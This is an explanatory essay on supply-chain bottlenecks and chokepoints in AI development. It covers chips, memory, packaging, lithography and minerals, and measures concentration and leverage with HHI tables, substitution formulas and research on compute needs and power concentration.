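# Bottlenecks in AI's Inputs and the Power of Those Who Control Them

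## AI's inputs and what makes one of them a bottleneck

Producing an AI model takes refined minerals, factory tools, chips, memory, electricity, cooling water, buildings and a lot of money. Some of these inputs run short, and some come almost entirely from a single firm or country. Bottleneck analysis is the study of which inputs hold back AI development at a given time, who controls them, and what they can do with that control. Its tools come mostly from economics, particularly production theory and measures of market concentration. Governments have a practical interest in the answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that states had already invested heavily in domestic chip production and restricted sales of computing hardware to competing countries.

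### From minerals to a working model

In the supply chain, "upstream" means closer to the raw materials, and "downstream" means closer to the finished model and its users. Minerals are furthest upstream. Smelters make silicon from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust, and refiners recover gallium, a metal that some chips need, as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. The electricity supply also needs copper for solar panels and wind turbines, rare-earth magnets for some of those turbines, and lithium and graphite for grid batteries. The economist Akimitsu (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that a shift to wind and solar power therefore replaces a dependence on fuels with a dependence on mined and refined metals.

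AI also depends on the tools used to make chips. Engineers lay out a chip's circuits with specialised design software, and a factory prints those circuits on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the OECD's survey *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports that no other firm has managed to bring an alternative to market. The most advanced factories also take years to build and cost so much that only very large firms can earn the money back.

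The main AI chip is the accelerator, which performs the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs accelerators but owns no factories, so it pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Each accelerator combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and passes it quickly to the logic die. A step called advanced packaging places the logic die and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot connect them densely enough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data project from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, shows that few firms supply these parts and services. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory.

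Finished accelerators go into data centres, where thousands of them work in parallel over very fast networks. The building needs cooling, often with water, and a large, steady supply of electricity. The OECD cites a British finding that the energy to run and cool the equipment is a data centre's largest operating cost. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the biggest sites and rent computing time to AI developers.

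Capital pays for every step in the chain. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Money and computing often come from the same source. When Amazon invested another $4 billion in the AI developer Anthropic in November 2024, Anthropic named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner.

In the data centre, developers train the model, which means running it over vast amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. They then deploy it, running many copies at once for users. Both stages use accelerators, and both also depend on data, algorithms and skilled people, which are not mined or manufactured. The model learns from the data. Algorithms determine what the hardware does with the data, and a better algorithm produces a more capable model on the same hardware. Skilled people produce the algorithms, prepare the data and run the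 training. Their contribution can be large even when data and hardware stay the same. Sastry and colleagues note that the inventors of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, had about as much data and computing power as earlier researchers.

Data and algorithms matter less for control because they are easy to copy, and one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others. A developer may keep an algorithm secret for a time, but nobody can take it back once it is out. An accelerator can be in only one place at a time, and its maker can refuse to sell it. Most of the argument about power over AI therefore concerns hardware and what it depends on.

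### Why only the scarcest input sets the limit

A bottleneck is an input whose limited supply currently holds back progress, so that more of the other inputs would help little. Suppose that one accelerator takes one logic die, one place on a packaging line and eight stacks of memory, and that none of these can replace another. The number of accelerators the industry can finish is then the smallest of the number of logic dies, the number of packaging places, and the number of memory stacks divided by eight. The table gives invented supplies for a single quarter, each as the number of accelerators it would be enough for.

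| Situation | Logic | Packaging | Memory | Accelerators finished | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | Packaging |
| Packaging triples | 500,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | Memory |
| Memory then doubles | 500,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 500,000 | Logic |

At the start, 300,000 logic dies are left unused, so making more of them would not raise output. Tripling the packaging raises output by only 50%, because memory runs out first. The memory makers then control the scarce input instead of the owner of the packaging line, although nothing about the memory makers has changed.

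The industry went through roughly this sequence between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI identifies advanced packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. It estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. As the packaging shortage eased, memory became scarcer. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. It also expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, as new accelerators move to a manufacturing process that other chips also use. In September 2026, *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) described continuing shortages across industries caused by AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory.

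The evidence for this sequence is partly indirect. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of accelerators used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. AI buyers can therefore get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and personal computers, while getting much more packaging or memory requires new capacity. However, a high share does not prove a shortage. Hardly anyone outside AI buys high-bandwidth memory, so AI firms would take most of it even in a glut. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three memory makers had effectively sold out.

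Unlike the inputs in the table, real inputs can also replace one another to some extent. A designer can put less memory on a chip, or a developer can use older chips and train for longer. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or supplier can replace another. It is zero in the table, and the higher it is, the less a shortage of any one input hurts.

### Scarce inputs and controlled inputs

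A bottleneck is a matter of quantity, whether or not anyone in particular controls the input. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain where one or a few holders control access and can refuse it, and it need not be scarce in normal times.

Connections to the electricity grid are scarce, but many separate parties grant them. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years to connect, up from less than two in 2008, and that plants with a combined capacity of roughly 2,600 gigawatts are waiting. These delays can stop a data centre as surely as a lack of chips. But they come from physical limits and slow approvals in many places, and no single firm or office could cut off every AI developer in the country.

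Gallium is nearly the opposite case. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, but in normal times anyone who wants the metal can buy it, at a price that adds almost nothing to the cost of a chip. China controls the supply because it has the refineries; the aluminium ores that contain gallium are widespread. Gallium is therefore a chokepoint but not a bottleneck, though an export ban could make it a bottleneck within months, as soon as buyers ran through their stocks.

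Demand for the newest accelerators exceeds supply, and only a few companies make or sell them. Nvidia sells over 80% of the graphics chips that AI developers use, and TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99% of the world's accelerators relied on its technology.

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, argues that a true chokepoint has no substitutes in the short term, so having few suppliers is not enough to make one. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and American shelves emptied when China curbed exports. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Fishman concludes that masks were never a true chokepoint, though the distinction probably mattered little to the hospitals that ran out in the spring of 2020. Whether an input is a chokepoint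 depends partly on how long its users can wait for a substitute. A new chip factory takes years to build, so whoever controls a chokepoint in chip-making has far more time to exploit it than China had with masks.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which supply of an input lies with few firms or countries. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI):

HHI = 10,000 × the sum of squared shares

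Each share is a fraction of the whole market. If three suppliers hold 60%, 30% and 10%, the squares of their shares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. These add up to 0.46, which gives an HHI of 4,600. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with very many small suppliers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. In the example, the biggest has 60% of the sales but accounts for 3,600 of the 4,600 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.2 here.

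Under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's rules for judging mergers, a market that scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index counts as highly concentrated. A market of five equal firms scores 2,000, and one of six scores 1,667. The threshold is meant to flag mergers that might weaken competition, so it doesn't show whether a supplier could coerce its customers. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945 for a purpose closer to that second question, measuring the economic power of nations (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026, *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*).

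The HHI can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated by firm or by country. If ten refiners each have a tenth of the market, the HHI by firm is 1,000, which no competition authority would worry about. If nine of them are in the same country, the HHI by country is 10,000 × (0.9² + 0.1²), or 8,200. If that country's government can order all nine to stop exporting, it controls a chokepoint that no single refiner does. The index also doesn't account for substitutes, so the mask trade of 2020 would have scored high on it.

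### From holding an input to having power

Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by threatening to withhold, or promising to supply, something it needs. In the basic case Clayton and colleagues describe, country A supplies parts to country B and threatens to stop unless B meets some demand. B gives in if losing the parts would be worse for it than obeying. B's outside option is what it could still achieve after refusing, and the better that option is, the weaker the threat.

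A holder can therefore control a chokepoint and still have little leverage. The buyer may have enough stock to last while it looks for another supplier, or the holder may need the buyer just as much. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives the example of the United States and Taiwan. Many of the leading firms in chip design, software and cloud computing are American, but they rely heavily on Asian factories for manufacturing, memory and packaging. Taiwan's factories in turn need foreign equipment, materials and customers. Either side could do the other great harm, but it would also suffer for doing so.

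A supplier can profit from a shortage without gaining leverage over what its customers do. The memory shortage has been so severe that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines in them. These offers don't show that SK Hynix could tell those customers which models to train or what safety tests to run, and a supplier content with a high price may never try.

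Holding a scarce input can give someone power over how AI is developed, including who gets to build the largest models and on what conditions. The questions are when it does and how an outsider could tell. Analysts have mostly either asked experts to rate each input or built quantitative models to estimate what a buyer would lose in a cut-off. The record of past cut-offs is a poor check on both methods because it leaves out the cases in which leverage worked best. Clayton and colleagues point out that nobody has to carry out the most powerful threats, because the targets comply first.

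## How control of an input can become power over AI

Controlling an input gives a firm or government power over AI only if seven conditions all hold.

| Link | What has to be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Need | AI development needs the input | Developers get the same results with less of it |
| Slow supply | Nobody can expand supply quickly | New factories open within months, as with masks in 2020 |
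| Few holders | One or a few parties control the input | Many separate offices each grant a little of it |
| Refusal | The holder can lawfully and practically withhold it | A contract obliges the holder to deliver, or resellers pass the goods on |
| Unequal harm | A refusal hurts the target more than the holder | The holder depends on the target's orders |
| Concession | The threat changes how the target develops AI | The target pays a higher price and changes nothing else |
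| Lasting power | Such concessions add up to power that endures | The target finds another supplier and the concessions lapse |

Even if each of the seven conditions is likely, all seven may be unlikely to hold together. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the rest, all seven would hold in about one case out of five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The real odds are probably higher for the inputs that are hardest to make, because the conditions tend to occur together. Factories that take years to build keep newcomers out, so inputs that are slow to produce often have few holders. Slow production also leaves a target without another source.

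### Dependence and the outside option

Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which he wrote in 1941 and 1942 with Germany's pressure on its neighbours in mind. He argued that power comes from unequal dependence. Suppose two countries trade $10 billion of goods a year with each other. If one has total trade of $20 billion and the other has $1,000 billion, that $10 billion is half of the small country's trade and 1% of the large one's. Stopping it would be disastrous for the small country but only a nuisance for the large one. As Akimitsu summarises the danger, a large state can steer its trade towards smaller partners and later exploit their dependence.

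*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) explains that Adam Smith was less worried than Hirschman because he thought free trade would run through many small channels, so no country need fear losing any one of them. Hirschman saw that free trade could also produce a few very large channels, a description that fits the supply chain for AI chips.

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea from pairs of trading partners to whole networks, and called it weaponised interdependence. Global networks often run through a few hubs. As Akimitsu describes their argument, a state with legal authority over a hub can shut adversaries out of the network and gather information from what passes through it. This helps explain the refusal link, because the party able to withhold an input may not be its owner. ASML owns the technology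 for EUV lithography, but the Dutch government can forbid it to export the machines.

Economists have usually meant something narrower by economic power, namely a seller's ability to charge more than an item costs to make. Clayton and colleagues use the word for the ability to make another party do something costly that it would otherwise not do. A higher price is one such thing, but so is a change of policy or the end of a research programme. The target accepts a demand only if

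value with access − cost of the demand ≥ value without access

The right-hand side is the target's outside option. Suppose an AI developer expects to earn $10 billion with a supplier's accelerators and $4 billion without them. It will accept any demand that costs it up to $6 billion and reject any that costs more. If a second supplier appears whose chips would let the developer earn $8 billion, the most the first supplier can demand falls to $2 billion, even though its chips are still better. A holder can also increase how much it can demand by making access more valuable, for instance by promising early deliveries.

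This calculation leaves out the holder's own loss, which determines whether anyone believes the threat. A supplier that would lose billions in sales by refusing a buyer may be bluffing. In a shortage, however, it can sell the same chips to another customer, so refusing one buyer costs it almost nothing. This is the main way scarcity adds to leverage, and the effect lasts only as long as the shortage.

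### Why the last few per cent of a market matter most

How good the outside option is depends on who else sells the input and how well their products replace the holder's. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, measure this with a model that is standard in trade economics. A buyer gets an input from several suppliers, and the elasticity of substitution between any two of them is the same number, ε, which must be greater than 1. Suppliers that account for a share s of the buyer's spending then cut it off. The buyer moves its orders to the others at unchanged prices, and the cost of the input bundle rises by the factor

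(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

In the model, P^(1−ε) is a sum with one term for each supplier, where P is the cost of one unit of the bundle. Each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending, so removing suppliers that account for a share s of spending leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum. Solving for P gives the formula.

With ε = 3, the factor is 1 divided by the square root of 1 − s. Losing 85% of supply multiplies the cost by about 2.6, and losing 95% multiplies it by about 4.5. The table also includes the two elasticities that Clayton and colleagues chose for their estimates, 1.78 for financial services and 6 for goods.

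| Share of supply lost | ε = 1.78 | ε = 3 | ε = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 85% | 11 times | 2.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 47 times | 4.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | about 370 times | 10 times | 2.5 times |

Leverage therefore grows slowly with market share at first, and very fast as the share nears 100%. At ε = 3, a holder whose share falls from 95% to 85% can impose less than half as much extra cost as before. A fall from 50% to 40% reduces the extra cost far less in absolute terms, because the holder could not impose much to begin with. At 100% the cost is infinite, as it would be for a chip factory cut off from ASML's EUV machines.

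A small amount of diversification can therefore greatly reduce a provider's leverage. Clayton and colleagues argue that a small or medium-sized economy can resist much of the pressure from a coalition that controls 90% of the market if another provider has the remaining 10%. The new provider doesn't gain the power that the coalition loses, because a provider with a 10% share can't threaten much.

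The formula covers only foreign suppliers, so it overstates the damage to a buyer that also has suppliers at home. The paper's full measure includes home suppliers and assumes that their products replace foreign ones half as easily as foreign ones replace each other. If a buyer spends half its budget for an input at home and ε = 3 among the foreign suppliers, losing 95% of foreign supply multiplies the cost of the whole input by 1.8 instead of 4.5. The measure also gives less weight to inputs on which the buyer spends little.

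Two other assumptions in the model have the opposite effect. One is that the buyer has time to rearrange its purchases, and the other is that it is too small to affect prices. If several large AI developers lost the same chip supplier at once, they would all bid for the remaining suppliers' capacity. If that capacity couldn't grow, some orders would go unfilled at any price, so a second supplier with a tenth of the market is good protection only if it can expand.

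### Cheap inputs and the cost share

A holder can exploit its position by raising the price or by refusing to sell, and the two work very differently for cheap and expensive inputs. Akimitsu states the rule for prices. If θ is the input's share of a product's total cost, then for small changes

percentage rise in the product's cost = θ × percentage rise in the input's price

If memory made up 30% of an accelerator's cost, a 10% rise in the price of memory would raise the accelerator's cost by 3%. If gallium made up 0.01% of a chip's cost, doubling the price of gallium would raise the chip's cost by 0.01%.

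A supplier of a very cheap input has almost no power through its price. But a factory that needs gallium and can't get any can't make the chip, so it stands to lose the chip's value, however cheap the metal is. Akimitsu concludes that cheap minerals threaten AI through lost supply.

Low cost also makes the threat easier to prepare for. A buyer can afford to store a year's supply, and it can pay a new refinery elsewhere several times the usual price without raising its own costs much. How long a cheap input gives its supplier leverage therefore depends mostly on the size of those stocks and the time it takes to build that refinery. An expensive input with no substitute is much harder to stockpile or to produce elsewhere.

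### Whether better models need ever more computing power

Nobody trains a large model without accelerators, so the need link appears to hold for them. But economists disagree about whether developers must keep adding computing power to make progress or could use more research effort instead. AI systems now do part of that research, so the supply of research effort might multiply within months, while chip factories take years to build. If research effort can replace experiments, a developer that loses access to new chips can keep improving its models with the chips it has. If every promising idea needs a large test, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips, and chip suppliers will have more leverage than they do now.

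Computing and researchers' labor are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, and Whitfill and Wu measured how much more computing per employee the firms used in response. A strong response suggests that firms can easily replace researchers with computing. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two substitutes.

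Another version of the estimate accounted for the growth of AI models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest model, its cost rises every year, and the relevant input is the number of such experiments a firm can run. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

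I would not put much weight on either number.

The study has 27 observations from four firms. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

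The history of algorithms is better evidence that computing power remains necessary. An earlier study estimated that language models in 2023 needed only 1/22,000 of the calculations they needed in 2012 to reach the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small model and measured how much more computing it needed. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed at small scale by less than a factor of ten.

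Most of the gain that could be reconstructed came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer and from a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. A developer with few chips would have gained little from these changes. The test models were tiny, with under 30 million adjustable numbers, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

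*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests another explanation for the same finding: researchers may have discovered algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. A developer cut off from new chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller ones.

Other evidence is thin. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent repeated eight research tasks on much faster chips. The average score of its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, apparently because the agent designed poor experiments on either hardware. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), computing power came up as a limit in 11 interviews, but some researchers regarded it as an engineering problem that more investment would solve. In *What if automating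 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed and think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Outsiders lack the data to settle this.

For now, anyone who wants to train the most capable models depends on a supply of chips. That dependence is weakest for a developer that already owns many. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems can do expert research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Refusing that developer its next shipment might slow it down much less than refusing a newcomer its first.

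### What a threat can obtain

Getting a target to change how it develops AI is harder than getting it to pay more. One reason is that the holder may have power over the wrong party. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives the example of an American threat to withhold exports from a small European country unless its firms give up equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The threat might mainly hurt firms that never intended to buy from Huawei.

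The United States could instead threaten the country's government, which would count the losses of all its firms and could order the Huawei customers to stop. But the government would be harder to persuade in one respect. It would take into account that each firm that drops the equipment makes it less useful to others, whereas the firms consider only their own losses.

A company that controls an input to AI may not deal directly with the party it wants to influence. A memory maker can hurt the companies that design accelerators, but those companies don't decide what an AI developer trains. The memory maker would have to persuade them to pass its demands on to their customers. Cloud companies are closer to the decision. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that their terms of service can specify which research they permit and when they may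 suspend an account.

A holder also needs to know whether the target has kept its promise. Checking whether a firm has stopped buying a rival's equipment is fairly easy, but checking whether it has abandoned a line of research is much harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that researchers who need large experiments are easier to detect. If small experiments were enough, chip suppliers would lose some of their leverage and governments would lose a way of checking compliance.

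### Feedback from computing power to revenue

A concession that lapses with the next delivery gives only temporary power. Feedback is one way a temporary advantage might last. Computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose money buys more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this loop to speed up by itself. Suppose 1% more capability raises a developer's budget by a%, and 1% more computing power raises capability by b%. If nothing else changes, the loop accelerates when a × b is greater than 1.

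They consider it obvious that some feedback of this kind already operates within AI firms. But they also note that AI developers' budgets come largely from investors and less from current revenue. Better models therefore help developers get more computing power partly by raising investors' expectations, and investors can change their minds.

In a different feedback loop, better models help find the algorithms for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since early 2025, based on engineers' reports of a fourfold speed-up. They think the reported speed-up is too high, but also that the effect is growing.

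Neither loop has to concentrate power, even if it makes AI progress very fast. Suppose one developer has twice the computing power of another, and each spends its revenue on computing power for the next round. If revenue is proportional to computing power, the lead stays at two to one however fast both grow. If twice the computing power brings in 2.3 times the revenue, and the same pattern continues, the lead widens to 2.3 to one after one round and 2.7 to one after two. If it brings in only 1.7 times the revenue, the smaller developer catches up.

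The limited usage data available doesn't show one provider far ahead of the rest. Akimitsu reports that in July 2026 the largest provider had 19% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, though one service is a poor sample of the whole market. But if leads start to widen, whoever allocates scarce chips early on will influence who is ahead long after the shortage ends.

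### Governing without the cooperation of many

The argument that a lead in AI could become lasting political power rests on the fact that rulers and executives depend on other people to carry out their decisions. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay or leak, and engineers can resign. If AI systems could do their work, whoever controlled those systems would no longer need these people's cooperation.

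Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that a sudden acceleration of AI could give one party that ability. Over a longer period, they argue, automating the main functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose support anyone needs to seize or keep power. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect might last, because rapid change could give elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions that would go on serving them afterwards.

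This argument is about systems that don't exist yet, and it assumes that AI can reliably do the work of police, soldiers and administrators and that it obeys the people who control it. Chan and colleagues also describe ways the outcome might be avoided. AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, which would give societies time to respond, or the technology could spread quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. The spread of the technology is a better answer to the first part of their argument than to the second, because it would help a rival state keep up but do little for officials whose own government had automated their jobs.

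### Divided vetoes, new suppliers and replaced workers

Different parties hold different inputs, so their vetoes may check one another. The Netherlands can block lithography machines, Taiwan can block packaging, and China can block gallium. None of them can build an advanced AI system alone, and each has to expect retaliation. A veto also only allows its holder to stop someone else's model, not to produce its own.

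This objection is serious, but it depends on the holders not cooperating. Suppose two suppliers each have 45% of a market with ε = 3. Either one alone can raise a buyer's cost by about 35%. Together they can raise it by about 216%, about three times the sum of the increases they could impose separately. If each instead controls a different input that nobody can replace, either can already stop production alone, but in an alliance neither has to fear retaliation from the other. Dividing vetoes among several holders also restrains newcomers more than it restrains a developer whose data centres are already full of chips. Clayton and colleagues list the behaviour of several great powers with leverage over one another as an open problem.

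Another objection is that leverage undermines itself, because targets build alternatives once they expect threats. In the simplest version of the model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, every other country completely cuts itself off from the dominant supplier, even though all of them would be better off trading in a world without coercion. The supplier does better if it can commit to making only limited demands.

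That result suggests that a sensible holder will use its leverage sparingly, so that the leverage lasts longer and is harder to observe. A holder can also keep its prices low so that rivals never reach an efficient size. Building an alternative also takes time. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a strategy game about competition in AI. Players regularly hoarded researchers, data and computing power, and disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it. The game's rules reflect its designers' beliefs, so this is weak evidence about the real world. But if AI is advancing quickly, a delay of a few years could decide who leads, even if the target has its own factories by the end of it.

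The most serious objection to bottleneck analysis is that AI may concentrate power no matter who owns the inputs. If AI systems replace workers and officials, any government with enough of them needs the consent of fewer people, even if hundreds of firms sell cheap chips. Control of inputs would still affect how many governments and companies had such systems, and whether an outsider could attach conditions to them. But spreading the inputs more widely would mainly protect states and companies from one another, so people living under an automated government would need some other protection.

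## The same inputs measured by market share and by simulated cut-offs

The number of parties that hold an input is the easiest of the seven conditions to measure. Market researchers and government statisticians publish market shares for most steps in the chain, and anyone can calculate an HHI from them. Estimating how a refusal would affect the buyer is harder, because it takes a model of who buys what from whom and how well they can replace it. Economists have built such models for whole economies, and the United States government uses one to help decide which minerals it officially calls critical.

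### One concentration scale from models to minerals

Akimitsu calculated the HHI for layers all along the chain, with figures as of July 2026. The last column shows the number of equal-sized holders that would produce each score.

| Layer | Counted by | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | Firm | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
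| Chip design software | Firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining | Country | 79% | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced packaging | Firm | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | Country | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Graphite processing | Country | 93% | 8,649 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | Country | 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | Firm | 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

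Concentration is lowest in models and cloud computing, which regulators watch most closely, and highest in the tools and materials far upstream. Models and cloud computing both fall below 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu concludes that competition law has the least reach where concentration is worst. An American merger review has no power over a Chinese refinery and can't create a second maker of lithography machines.

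Some sources report small suppliers only as a combined total. Akimitsu counts that total as part of the market but doesn't square its share. This treats the total as very many tiny suppliers, so each score is a lower bound. For the size of the market, he uses the source's published figure, or the sum of the listed suppliers if that is larger. For minerals, when two editions of the official statistics differ, he uses the later one.

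The first of these rules hardly matters in the most concentrated markets. TSMC's 90% share gives packaging a score of 8,100, and the score would be 8,200 if a single rival held the other 10%. The scores for packaging and for the processing of cobalt, rare earths and graphite are the square of the leader's share, so they add no information beyond that share. They also understate differences between holders at the highest shares, where leverage grows fastest. A holder with 99% of a market scores only about a fifth more than one with 90%, but at an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing the 99% holder would multiply a buyer's cost by 10, compared with 3.2 for the 90% holder.

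Akimitsu labels every figure with one of four confidence tiers. "Measured" figures come from an official count, such as each country's gallium output, and "derived" figures are calculated from measured ones. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates, such as an industry body's shares for cobalt refining. "Proxy" figures stand in for something nobody has counted, as cloud revenue does for installed computing power. The mineral production figures are therefore the most reliable. The figures for AI itself are weaker because the model use figure comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, and several chip-making figures are market researchers' estimates.

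### Counting firms or counting countries

The model layer looks dispersed when measured by firm and concentrated when measured by country. Its HHI across the firms that release frontier models was about 490 in 2025, even lower than the HHI for usage. The HHI across the developers' home countries rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, as the United States and China increased their lead over other countries.

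The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68, which gives a lower index of about 4,100. But usage supports the higher 2026 figure. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic and models from American developers drew 33%, which gives an index of about 5,400.

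The map mostly measures concentration by firm downstream and by country upstream, and that difference accounts for part of the slope. The three cloud companies that share 63% of the market are all American, so the HHI for cloud computing by country is at least 3,969. In memory, the HHI and SK Hynix's 57% share imply that Samsung and Micron each hold about a fifth of the market. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so the HHI for memory by country is about 6,600. Upstream layers still tend to score higher when every layer is measured the same way, but models and cloud computing no longer look like open markets.

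The right unit of analysis is whoever can refuse to supply the input. That is the firm when a cloud company might favour its own AI models, and the country when a government can stop all its firms from selling.

Akimitsu also scored mineral reserves, mining and refining separately, which bears on how quickly a new supplier could appear.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
|---|---|---|---|
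| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

In all four cases, the ore is more widely spread than the mines, and the mines are more widely spread than the refineries. China has 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt. Geology doesn't prevent other countries from refining, so they could in principle build their own plants. The scores don't measure how many years building them would take.

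Electricity has no HHI here. The wait for a grid connection is usually the main delay for a new data centre, and the HHI of electricity suppliers could be very low in a region with a long queue. Market shares can therefore miss a bottleneck completely, even though they can reveal a chokepoint.

### Concentration and market power

Economists have long warned against treating concentration as market power. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro, who warns that a firm may have a large share because it is better than its rivals, and that the share may be measured over something that isn't really a market. How the market is defined can determine whether concentration appears to rise or fall. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that between 1990 and 2014, concentration in the United States rose nationally but fell locally.

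Akimitsu replies that each of his upstream markets is a single technical step with few or no substitutes. A chip factory can't print the finest patterns without an EUV machine, so a high score there reflects real dependence. Where a market's boundary was debatable, as with cloud computing, he chose the broader definition, which gives a lower score.

The reply is convincing for lithography but less so for packaging. The packaging score covers CoWoS, which is TSMC's own name for its process, so the market is defined almost as one supplier's product. If Intel or Samsung can package the same accelerator differently, TSMC's true share is lower. The reply also addresses only substitutes, and Akimitsu acknowledges that a high share need not bring market power where the buyer is powerful or entry is easy. He assumes that substitution is hard and doesn't estimate an elasticity for any layer. A score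 near 10,000 is therefore a good reason to look closely at an input, but it doesn't measure how much harm a refusal to supply it would cause.

### What two countries lose when they stop trading

Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, estimated that cost directly for countries. They started from the OECD's table of who sold what to whom in 2022, which covers 80 economies with 50 industries each. For each of the 3,160 pairs of economies, they simulated a world in which neither sells to the other, while all other trade remains legal.

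In the simulation, 10% of the banned trade continues. Buyers and sellers who lose a partner turn to their other partners, in proportion to what they already trade with each. They fail to replace 30% of the displaced trade, so 27% of the original trade disappears. Prices stay fixed, and suppliers who can't meet all their orders ration their customers.

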